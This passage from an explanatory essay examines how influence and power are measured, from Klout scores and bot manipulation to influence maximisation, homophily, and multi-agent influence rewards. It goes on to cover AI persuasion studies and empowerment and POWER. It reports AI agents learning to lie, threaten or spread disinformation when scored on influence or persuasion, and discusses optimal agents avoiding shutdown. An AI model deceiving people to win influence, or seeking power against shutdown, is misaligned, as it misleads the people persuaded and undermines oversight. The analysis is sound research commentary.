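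Rao and colleagues support the score with a year-long experiment in which Klout offered free perks to users with scores from 10 to 80 and encouraged them to post about what they received. Of the posts by 87,675 users, 18,308 drew a total of 394,083 reactions. The average number of reactions rose steadily with the score, and users who scored 60 got about ten times as many as users who scored 30. The score therefore predicted reactions, as Klout's definition requires. But the score was itself calculated mainly from past reactions, and the experiment could not show whether anybody bought or believed anything because of a post.

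The engineers also compared Klout scores with the world tennis rankings and the *Forbes* list of powerful women. They reported agreement of 0.878 and 0.874, where 1 is perfect. These figures look wrong, because the engineers' formula gives about 0.65 for tennis and 0.99 for *Forbes* when applied to the scores they list. The result depends almost entirely on where Klout ranks the person at the top of the official list. Klout put Hillary Clinton first, as *Forbes* did, but it put Roger Federer ahead of Novak Djokovic, the top-ranked player. The tennis comparison was also a strange test, since players earn their ranking by winning matches.

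Klout scores for Starbucks and Airbnb rose and fell with the number of Google searches for them. The engineers treated this as evidence for the score, but a measure of fame should show the same pattern. The Scientific American post recommends treating the scores with caution because Justin Bieber had a perfect 100 and President Obama only 91. Those scores may still have been accurate, since Bieber may well have induced more reactions than Obama did. In that case, the objection is to Klout's definition of influence.

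### Bots with high scores

*Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (Freitas, Ghosh and colleagues, 2014) tested how far simple automated accounts could raise their scores. The researchers created 120 bots with names, photographs and short biographies, and ran them for 30 days. Each bot became active at random intervals of up to an hour (up to two hours for the less active half), posted or reposted something, and followed a few people from a list of 200 targets. Half of the bots only copied other people's tweets for their posts. The other half also generated sentences from word sequences in their targets' tweets, which produced lines such as "take me to fernandos and you'll see".

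Twitter suspended 38 of the 120 bots. Together, the 120 bots attracted 4,999 follows from 1,952 accounts, and 1,187 accounts replied to or mentioned them, or reposted or liked their tweets. A fifth of the bots reached Klout scores above 35, which would have met Chevrolet's threshold for a test drive. The highest score among them was 42. The researchers also looked up the scores of the organisers of an academic conference on online social networks. One scored 38, and another, who co-wrote the study, scored 27.

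The three highest-scoring bots were very active accounts that only copied tweets and followed people who wrote about software. But on average, the bots that generated half of their sentences got more replies and reposts than the bots that copied everything.

The people who reacted to these bots were mostly real users, as far as anyone could tell, so a defender of Klout could say that the bots had some influence. Zhang and colleagues tested Klout and two similar services, Kred and Retweet Rank, with bots that this defence does not cover. They bought 1,000 Twitter accounts for $57 and wrote a program to control them. For their experiments on influence scores, they used accounts that had never interacted with anybody outside the group.

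In one experiment, ten bots received 10 new followers a day for ten days and then 100 a day for another ten, all from other bots. A separate group of ten bots received 10 reposts a day, then 100, then 1,000, for ten days each. The new followers raised the bots' scores on Kred and Retweet Rank but not on Klout. The reposts raised all three scores, and by the end the scores that had risen were higher than those of 90 per cent of users.

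Klout was somewhat harder to manipulate. The researchers gave other bots 100 reposts a day for a week, made by 1, 10 or 100 accounts. The number of accounts made no difference to scores on Kred and Retweet Rank, but more accounts meant a higher score on Klout. Manipulating Klout therefore took more accounts, which cost less than six cents each. With 1,000 reposts a day, bots reached the 90th percentile on all three services within two days. On Klout this meant a score of 50, when the average was about 20. The bots never got close to the maximum score, perhaps because there were only 1,000 of them, but Twitter suspended none of them.

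These isolated bots influenced nobody, even under Klout's own definition. Their posts did not induce the reposts, because the program would have ordered the same number whatever the posts contained. All three scores failed the test of discriminant validity because they rose with the volume of reposts even without influence. By contrast, people did follow and answer the bots that Freitas and colleagues ran, so Klout was measuring roughly what its makers had defined. The definition is at fault if an account that copies strangers' tweets can outrank a researcher who studies social networks for a living.

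Zhang and colleagues proposed counting only interactions from credible users, and tested this defence in simulations. It would exclude crude botnets, but somebody would have to decide who is credible. Ordinary users could also raise their scores without buying accounts. Klout's product director advised them to tweet more often, stick to one topic, get to know people with high scores and stay upbeat.

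The prices and the two-day timetable are from Twitter more than a decade ago, so they do not show how well X or anyone else detects bots now. But follower and repost counts are still public, and a score based only on the number of reactions will count bought reactions the same as earned ones.

### Choosing whom to approach

Influence scores rank people one at a time. If the charity can brief only two tenants about a new rent register, it shouldn't necessarily choose the two with the highest scores, because they may talk to the same neighbours. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos turned the choice of such a group into a mathematical problem in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2003). The problem is usually called influence maximisation.

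One of their models, the independent cascade model, treats each person as either active (they have adopted the product or idea) or inactive. The campaign activates a starting group, the seed set. When a person v becomes active, v gets one chance to activate each inactive neighbour w, and succeeds with probability p(v,w). Anyone activated this way gets one chance with each of their own inactive neighbours in the next round. The process ends when a round activates nobody.

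The expected spread of a seed set S, written σ(S), is the average number of people who are active at the end, including the seeds. Suppose Ana has a 0.5 chance of activating Ben, and Ben has a 0.4 chance of activating Cal. With Ana as the only seed, the expected spread is

σ({Ana}) = 1 + 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 1.7.

Finding the k seeds with the largest expected spread is NP-hard, which means that no known fast method always finds the best group. Kempe and colleagues showed that a simple "greedy" method nonetheless does well. It starts with no seeds and repeatedly adds the person who most increases the spread, given those already chosen, until it has k seeds.

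Suppose that each of three tenants is certain to persuade the neighbours listed here, and that nobody else persuades anyone.

| Possible seed | Neighbours persuaded | Spread alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 5 |
| Bea | 1, 2 and 5 | 4 |
| Carl | 3, 4 and 6 | 4 |

The greedy method picks Ada first. Bea would then add only herself and neighbour 5, because Ada has already reached neighbours 1 and 2. Carl would also add two people, so the final spread is 7 either way. The best pair, Bea and Carl, would reach 8, but the method misses it because it cannot undo its first choice. It still achieves 88 per cent of the best possible spread.

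Bea adds four people to an empty seed set but only two once Ada is in it. This is an example of diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. If every member of a seed set S also belongs to a larger set T, then for any further person v,

σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S) ≥ σ(T ∪ {v}) − σ(T).

To prove that this always holds in the independent cascade model, Kempe and colleagues imagine tossing a coin in advance for every pair of neighbours to settle whether an attempt at persuasion would succeed. They keep only the connections on which it would. A seed then activates everyone it can reach along those connections. An extra seed adds only the people whom the existing seeds cannot reach, and enlarging the seed set can never increase that number. Since this is true for every possible set of tosses, it is also true on average.

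Because returns diminish, the greedy method always gets at least about 63 per cent of the best possible spread. At any stage, adding all k members of the best seed set would close the gap between the current spread and the best one. At least one of them would therefore close a kth of the gap or more alone, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best spread, which is 25 per cent for two seeds, about 35 per cent for ten, and never more than 1/e, or roughly 37 per cent. In practice a computer has to estimate σ by simulating the cascade thousands of times, which lowers the guarantee very slightly.

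The method also did well on a network of 10,748 physicists in which co-authors were linked. In a related model, where people adopt an idea once enough of their neighbours have, the greedy seeds reached about 18 per cent more people than the physicists with the most co-authors did. In an independent cascade with a 10 per cent chance of activation for each joint paper, one well-chosen seed activated almost a quarter of the network. Adding more well-connected physicists barely increased the spread, because the first seed was very likely to reach them anyway. With more than 12 seeds, choosing people at random worked better than choosing the best-connected.

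All of this assumes that the probabilities are known. Kempe and colleagues chose simple values for their experiments and set aside the question of how to infer real ones from data.

### Influence or resemblance

Counting how often w adopted something after v did doesn't reliably estimate p(v,w), because w may have adopted it for reasons other than v's influence. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate this with a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Joey's friend Ian might jump because Joey's example inspires him. He might also jump because the two became friends through a shared love of roller coasters, and people who love roller coasters are more inclined to jump off bridges, or because the bridge is collapsing under them both.

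Suppose Ian jumps after his friend Joey does. If Joey influenced him, restraining Joey would have made Ian less likely to jump. If the reason is instead homophily, the tendency of similar people to be connected, Ian would have jumped anyway. Someone who only watches them jump can't tell which explanation is correct.

A small calculation shows how large the illusion can be. Suppose half of the tenants on an estate are keen on campaigning, and half are not. Keen tenants are friends only with keen tenants, and the others only with each other. Each keen tenant has a 0.8 probability of signing a petition, and each of the others has a 0.1 probability. Everybody decides alone, so no one influences anyone. If a tenant's friend has signed, the friend is probably keen, so the tenant probably is too:

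P(signs | friend signed) = (8/9 × 0.8) + (1/9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.72.

The same calculation for tenants whose friend has not signed gives about 0.23. Anyone who read the difference as influence would conclude that a friend's signature raises the probability of signing by almost 50 percentage points, when its true effect is zero.

If researchers knew who was keen, they could compare keen tenants only with each other, and the difference would disappear. Shalizi and Thomas prove that if an unrecorded trait like this affects both friendships and behaviour, even unlimited data on who adopted what and when cannot separate influence from homophily without strong further assumptions. They discuss a careful study of the spread of an online service, which matched users on 46 recorded characteristics before comparing those who had adopters among their contacts with those who had none. The remaining difference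 could still include the effect of an unrecorded characteristic.

Knowing which of two friends changed first does not show that one influenced the other. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, imagines two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because injuries have forced both of them to give up running. Pat soon gains weight, and Lee does so some months later. Both gained weight because of their injuries, although Lee appears to have followed Pat's example. Controlling for their earlier weights would not help, since the injuries affect how their weights change over time. Two friends can also respond at different speeds to a change in their shared environment, such as fast-food restaurants replacing their local gym and grocery shop.

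Ogburn concludes that resemblance alone can make an association between friends stronger in one direction when the friendship is one-sided. If Pat names Lee as a friend but Lee doesn't name Pat, Lee may still be the person most like Pat among everyone Pat knows, while Lee knows somebody who is even more like Lee. Some researchers had argued that the stronger association must be influence, because resemblance should work equally in both directions. Ogburn's point also weakens an argument by Cha and colleagues, who found that Twitter users returned only about 10 per cent of follows and predicted from this that follow links represent influence and not homophily. People can follow an account because they already share its owner's views, whether or not the owner follows them back.

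Researchers can better separate influence from similarity between friends if they measure enough of the traits that affect either friendships or behaviour. They can also compare a person's friend with someone who is just as similar to that person but could not have influenced them, and treat only the friend's additional association as influence. An experiment is more convincing, but as Shalizi and Thomas remark, researchers usually can't make one person do something to see whether a friend follows.

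To use influence maximisation well, the charity would need to know how what people do after it approaches a seed differs from what they would have done anyway, as in Dahl's formula. Suppose a tenant has ten followers and, according to the charity's records, each follower signs a petition with probability 0.30 after the tenant does. Ignoring any further spread, the expected spread is 1 + (10 × 0.30) = 4 signatures, including the tenant's. But if each follower would have signed with probability 0.25 anyway, the tenant causes only 10 × (0.30 − 0.25) = 0.5 further signatures.

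The correction can change which person the charity should approach. Suppose a second tenant also has ten followers, but they are less interested in housing.

| | First tenant | Second tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a follower signs after the tenant does | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability that the follower would have signed anyway | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Expected spread, including the tenant | 4 | 3 |
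| Further signatures that the tenant causes | 0.5 | 1.8 |

An agent that takes its probabilities from the records will approach the first tenant and get less than a third of the further signatures the second would have brought in. The 63 per cent guarantee does not protect the charity from this mistake, because it applies to the spread calculated from whatever probabilities the agent uses.

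## Influence as a change in what others do or believe

Counterfactual influence is the difference between what someone does and what they would have done without the influencer's act. The charity can't rerun a week to see whether a tenant would have signed the petition without her neighbour's example, but researchers who train software agents in a simulated world can do something very close to that. They can stop the simulation at any moment, change one agent's action, leave everything else as it was and calculate what the other agents would then have done. This takes little enough computation that they can calculate influence at every step and use it as a target.

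### A reward for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with agents that collect apples in simple video games. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn more of a number, the reward. An ordinary agent in these games earns its reward from apples. The researchers gave some agents a second reward for influence, so that agent k's total reward at each moment was

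r = αe + βc,

where e is the reward from the game, c is the influence reward, and α and β are weights that the researchers choose.

To calculate c, the program takes the action k has just chosen and looks up how likely another agent, j, is to respond with each of its possible actions. In the simplest version, it reads these probabilities directly from j's neural network. It then swaps in the other actions k could have taken and looks up j's probabilities again, keeping j's view of the game and memory unchanged. It averages the results, weighting each of k's actions by the probability that k would have chosen it. This average describes how j would behave if j ignored k. The influence reward is the distance between j's actual probabilities and this average.

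For the distance, Jaques and colleagues mainly use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities P and Q over the same actions x, it is

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x) / Q(x)).

The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical, and it grows as P favours actions that Q makes unlikely. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The full influence reward adds up the divergences for all the other agents:

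c = Σ_j D_KL( p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ),

where a_j and a_k are the two agents' actions and s_j is what j can see.

Suppose k signals either "go" or "stay", each half the time. After "go", j moves with probability 0.9, and after "stay" with probability 0.1. On average j moves with probability 0.5. If k has just signalled "go", its reward is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

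k earns the same reward for "stay", so its average reward is also 0.53 bits. This average is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other. Seeing k's signal reduces an observer's uncertainty about whether j will move from 1 bit to 0.47 bits.

The program changes only k's action and holds j's view fixed, so it does not count similar behavior as influence. For example, two agents may head for the same tree because both have seen an apple on it, but the apple adds nothing to the reward. In records of who signed a petition after whom, similar behavior can be mistaken for influence.

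### Where the reward departs from ordinary influence

The influence reward is the same whether k's action helps or obstructs j. For example, j may change its plans as much when k blocks the path to an apple tree as when k points the way to one. To check that the reward worked, Jaques and colleagues built a small game in which one agent is trapped in a box and another can either let it out or keep eating apples. An agent rewarded only for eating apples never opened the box, while one trained with the influence reward opened it in 88 per cent of runs, because freeing the other agent changed its behaviour a lot. If the game had included a switch that trapped a free agent, the same reward would presumably have encouraged the agent to press it.

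The reward also depends on how often k varies its behaviour. Dahl's policeman, who gets drivers to turn when they would otherwise have gone straight, would score zero if he gave every car the same order, because the program would compare the drivers' response to that order with an average containing only that response. The table gives mutual information and Dahl's M (the difference an order makes to the probability of the response) for the two agents in the example.

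| How k signals and j responds | Dahl's M for "go" | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Signals each half the time, j obeys | 0.8 | 0.53 bits |
| Signals each half the time, j does the opposite | −0.8 | 0.53 bits |
| Signals "go" 99% of the time, j obeys | 0.8 | 0.02 bits |
| Always signals "go", j obeys | 0.8 | 0 |

In the third row, k earns almost nothing for the usual "go" and about 2.4 bits for the rare "stay". An agent with no other reward would do best to choose between the signals by tossing a coin, which few people would call the behaviour of an influential person. The score of zero would also seem absurd to a commander whose troops always advance when he tells them to.

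### What the agents learned

In the two main games, an agent's own gain conflicts with the good of its five-agent group. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so greedy picking depletes the supply. Agents can also fire a beam that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. Jaques and colleagues compared the group's total reward near the end of training.

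| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from apples only | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalises unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence as predicted by the agent itself | 392 | 588 |

All three versions of the influence reward beat agents trained only to collect apples, but no version beat the earlier method in both games. These results come from the best settings found in a search, with five random starts for each.

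In the last version, agents no longer have access to each other's networks. Each agent learns to predict what the others will do and rewards itself for the influence it estimates it has had. Inaccurate predictions make this reward unreliable, so the researchers gave it only while the other agent was in view.

In one Cleanup run, the influencer learned to move only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still, while the other agents wandered around waiting for apples to appear. An agent that could see the influencer but not the orchard could therefore tell from the influencer's movements whether there were apples to collect. The reward helped produce this signal because it favours varied behaviour, and constant movement would have conveyed no information. The influencer gained influence by making its movements depend on something useful to the other agents, the presence of apples.

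The group's total reward is also an imperfect measure of cooperation. In some Harvest runs, one agent never learned to pick apples, and the total rose because one fewer agent was depleting the orchard. The researchers excluded those runs. When they trained agents directly on the total reward in Cleanup, every solution that scored above 20 left at least one agent with nothing. The agents with the influence reward kept their lead when the researchers multiplied the total by an index of equality.

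### Whether messages rule out harmful influence

Jaques and colleagues concede that an agent might influence another "in a non-cooperative way", but they argue that influence through messages avoids the problem. In their messaging setup, each agent sends one of a few symbols at every step, and the influence reward trains only the choice of symbol. The listener learns how to move only from the reward for getting apples. It doesn't have to act on a message, so it should learn to respond only to messages that help it get apples.

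Across 100 combinations of settings and random starts, agents that were more influenced by messages also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This is weak evidence that the messages themselves helped, because settings that help agents learn well could raise both influence and earnings.

The argument does rule out messages that are worthless on average. It does not rule out lies. Suppose a listener gains one apple by following a true message and wastes half an apple's worth of time on a false one. If three-quarters of the messages are true, following them gains it

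(0.75 × 1) − (0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 0.63 apples

per message, so it should go on following all of them. The false messages change its behaviour as much as the true ones do, and earn the speaker the same influence reward. The listener would do better to ignore the speaker only if more than two-thirds of the messages were false. Jaques and colleagues say that a speaker who lies will lose influence over repeated meetings, and that this may not hold for agents that meet once. The arithmetic suggests that even repeated meetings leave room for a good deal of lying if the speaker has something to gain by it, such as an orchard to itself.

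Threats pass the test even more easily. Suppose an agent learns to send a symbol and then fire its beam at anyone who stays near its apples. The symbol gives the listener valuable information, because leaving saves it 50 points. The listener is free to ignore the message and leaves only because that raises its own reward, as the argument requires. Bachrach and Baratz would call this power, not influence, because the listener complies to avoid a penalty.

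### Saying whom the influence is for

Later researchers have changed what the reward counts. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) measures whether one agent's action can affect another's next state, such as its position, in the current situation. A robot close to another and in its path strongly influences it, whatever the first robot does next. To detect this, the program tries out actions that the agent might never choose, so in principle a commander with only one order would no longer score zero. The method still does not distinguish help from obstruction, but Du and colleagues use it where all agents share one reward, so the agents have little reason to obstruct each other.

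Du and colleagues also describe PMIC, a method that increases the mutual information associated with good collaboration and decreases that associated with bad collaboration. The method helps only if there is already a way to tell good collaboration from bad, such as the team's score.

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, point out that the influence reward credits an agent for affecting others "regardless of whether this benefits itself or its targets". They use empowerment instead, which is roughly an agent's capacity to affect its own future, and let the designer choose whose empowerment an agent should raise. The influence reward doesn't let the designer specify a beneficiary. In one simulation, an elastic tendon joins the tips of two pendulums, each driven by its own motor. When each raised its own empowerment and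 one was much stronger, the stronger pendulum tended to swing upright and hold the weaker one down. When the right-hand pendulum instead worked to raise the left-hand one's empowerment, the left-hand one got upright even in some cases where it was otherwise too weak to do so.

### Opinion change as a score

An agent in the game Cleanup that follows bad advice ends up with fewer apples, and training then makes it less likely to follow such advice again. But a voter who accepts a false figure about hospital waiting lists may never find out that it was false. Results from simulated listeners therefore provide little evidence about influence on people, which researchers measure by experiment.

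In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk to a persuader, and then rate it again. The persuasive effect is their average final rating minus that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Because people are assigned to the groups at random, the difference estimates counterfactual influence, and homophily can't explain it. An average effect of 10 points may mean that everyone moved 10 points or that a tenth of them moved 100.

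*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. On average, the conversations lasted nine minutes and moved people by 9.4 points. Conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

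The researchers also used the measure as a target, training a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models from Meta's Llama family and made a small one as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts differed less. Adapting the arguments to the individual listener added about 0.4 points.

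Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence persuaded people more than any of the seven other prompts, including those that called for storytelling or appeals to the listener's moral values. Its effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic "be as persuasive as you can" prompt. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

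Many of the claims were wrong. A language model with web search rated 466,769 of them and judged 81 per cent accurate overall. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. In the newer of two versions of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under the prompt for facts and evidence, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. Choosing replies by predicted persuasion lowered accuracy among the open models by 2.2 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points and make 22 checkable claims per conversation. Of these, 30 per cent, or six or seven claims, would be inaccurate, compared with about one per conversation in the average condition.

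False claims do not seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, its accuracy fell but its persuasiveness did not rise. Accuracy and persuasiveness did not always trade off, either. Training the open models to imitate earlier successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and left their persuasiveness about the same. The likelier explanation is that scoring a model on opinion change rewards it for making many claims but not for checking them.

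### Quantity against skill

Some of the same researchers later tested whether AI could beat people who are good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models from four companies with three groups: ordinary crowdworkers, the top tenth of 1,154 crowdworkers in a persuasion tournament, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000.

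| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowdworkers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best crowdworkers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours being coached with a tool that showed how far each of their conversations had shifted the listener and what the AI would have written at any point. They then made 54 per cent more checkable claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

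The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its advantage and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Much of its higher persuasion score therefore came from producing more text in less time. If the charity scored an agent on opinion change, the agent would have good reason to send very long messages, which a busy councillor probably wouldn't read as patiently as a paid survey participant.

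### Competing for sales, votes and attention

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, the models kept their general training and a separate program chose among their drafts, or they learned from conversations that had already persuaded people. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models directly on an audience's choices.

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, and three tasks: selling electronic goods, campaigning for real candidates for the United States Congress, and posting about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. Another language model simulated an audience of twenty people with different biographies, who each gave their thoughts and picked the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the first model to produce more messages like the majority's choice. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained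 it to predict the audience's thoughts. The prompts included instructions to stay truthful.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. The other figures are the percentages of messages that a third language model flagged before and after training.

| Task and measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
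| Sales: gain | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Elections: gain | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Social media: gain | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
| Social media: encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates of harm rose. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article gave at least 78. The exception was the rate of disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell by more than a quarter while the posts became more popular.

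El and Zou mostly quote relative increases, which sound more dramatic than absolute ones. Their 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation is Qwen's change from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. Qwen's 40 per cent rise in misrepresentation means that about four more sales pitches in a thousand contained it. Their abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation from Qwen, which was trained by a different method. Llama's disinformation in that task also rose, by 26 per cent, so the direction of the result is the same.

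The harms depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with bare demographic profiles, the trained models won by similar or larger margins, and misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Human judges compared only Llama's sales pitches, and they preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases. That supports the claim that simulated customers can stand in for real ones in judging a pitch's appeal, but not the claims about voters.

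The word "votes" also overstates what the experiment measured. Both campaign messages in each comparison promoted the same candidate, so a "vote" meant that a simulated person preferred one message to the other. A message could win every comparison without gaining the candidate any supporters.

### What a shift in opinion leaves out

A rating taken straight after a conversation doesn't measure how long the change lasts. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a month and found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of a few minutes' chat with GPT-4o remained. An agent scored only on the day could learn to prefer a script with a smaller lasting effect. Suppose one script moves tenants by 10 points and keeps 30 per cent of that effect after a month, while another moves them by 8 points and keeps half. The agent would prefer the first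 script, even though its effect after a month is 3 points and the second's is 4.

People may also change their answers without changing what they do. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children, which is evidence that persuasion by chat can change behaviour. But it is probably easier to persuade people to give to a well-known children's charity than to change their vote, since few start out opposed to the charity. When the goal is to win votes, it also matters where on the scale people move. A councillor whose support for a rent register rises from 45 to 55 may stop voting against it, while one who goes from 20 to 40 still votes against it despite moving twice as far.

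The score is also the same whether the agent persuades people with reasons or deceives them. Suppose two tenants each move 10 points towards supporting the register, one because the agent showed her the city's eviction records and the other because it invented a figure. Bachrach and Baratz would distinguish these cases, and so would the tenants if they learned what had happened. A designer could try to count only the part of a shift that remains after people learn which claims were false. This would take a lot of work, because somebody would have to check the claims and contact the listeners again.

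It would also require deciding what counts as deception. A fact-checker can deal with the invented silicone, but El and Zou consider "high-quality materials" a grey area when the product description doesn't support it. They treat populist rhetoric as a harm even when it contains no false statement, because they think it oversimplifies issues and sets people against each other, though they admit that it can express genuine public feeling. A supporter of a populist party could accept all their figures and still object to counting populist rhetoric as a loss of honesty.

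## Power as the range of outcomes a person can bring about

The charity might want its agent to give tenants more power instead of gaining influence for itself. Scores for influence and persuasion are of little use for this because they measure what one party has done to another. The charity cares about what a tenant could bring about if she tried, which is "power to" rather than "power over". Three formulas for "power to" are empowerment, POWER and a newer measure based on goals. All three give higher scores to people who have more outcomes within reach, but they define "within reach" differently.

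### Empowerment

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a single quantity that any animal or robot would benefit from increasing, so that designers would not need a new objective for every task. The researchers noticed that sugar near a bacterium, money in a bank account and a chimpanzee's rank in its group all widen the choice of what to do next. Players of the board game Othello had similarly found that having more moves available usually means being in a better position.

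Simply counting a person's possible actions would not work, since some actions have the same result and others have unpredictable results. Klyubin and his co-authors instead treated actions as messages that an agent sends through the world to its own sensors. Empowerment is the most information that could get through:

E = max I(A; S),

where A is a sequence of actions, S is what the agent senses afterwards, I is the mutual information between them, and the maximum runs over every way of choosing among the actions. If k actions lead with certainty to k different results, E is log₂ k, so two results give 1 bit and eight give 3. If there are two actions and each misfires 10 per cent of the time, producing the other's result, then

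E = 1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits.

The influence reward also averaged 0.53 bits for an agent whose listener obeyed nine signals in ten, but it fell to zero if the agent always sent the same signal. The agent's empowerment is 0.53 bits in both cases, because empowerment is a maximum that takes into account signals the agent could send but never does. *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the measure with the same title, stresses that empowerment depends only on what an agent could do.

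The agent also has to be able to perceive the result. If a tenant's letter changes a draft policy and she never learns of the change, the letter adds nothing to her empowerment. But the result does not have to be useful in the ordinary sense. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a creature whose empowerment is higher because it can produce a flash of light in the dark and see it.

An assistant that maximised a person's empowerment could therefore serve them very badly. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One assistant blocks all four goals but lets the person use seven switches that have no effect on the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible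 histories, or 9 bits. Another assistant freezes the switches and lets the person attain whichever goal they like. The person can then reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or no goal at all, which makes only 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits, so this assistant scores lower than the one that blocks every goal.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, brought goals into the definition. They wanted to settle a dispute about AI, in which some researchers expected highly intelligent agents to seek power whatever their goals were, and others thought this expectation merely projected human instincts onto machines. They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and wrote their measure of it in capitals:

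POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here, s is the agent's current state, and R is a reward function, which represents a goal by assigning a number to every state. V*(s) is the largest total reward an agent starting from s could collect, with the reward at each later step multiplied by another factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1. The E now stands for an average over many reward functions drawn at random. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

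Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average reward of that state. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With three states to choose from, its POWER is 3/4.

The main result is that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the reasoning with the video game Pac-Man in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose the game can end with a ghost killing Pac-Man, with a cherry or with an apple, and these endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. For each order in which death is worth the most, swapping its value with the cherry's or the apple's makes survival the better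 choice. So survival is best in four of the six possible orders. The paper extends the result to agents that do not act optimally, provided that changing an agent's settings can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one.

These theorems concern what agents with unknown goals will tend to do. They do not show that a person's POWER is a good objective for a machine, and two features of the formula are reasons against using it as one. V* assumes that the person acts optimally, so a tenant who can't understand the council's website scores the same as one who can. POWER also depends on the distribution from which reward functions are drawn. As Turner and colleagues point out, if every function drawn rewards only the shut-down state, that state has the most POWER. This is not a problem for their theorems, which compare options across most distributions, but someone would have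 to choose a single distribution for a system built to maximise POWER.

### From the chance of reaching a goal to a score

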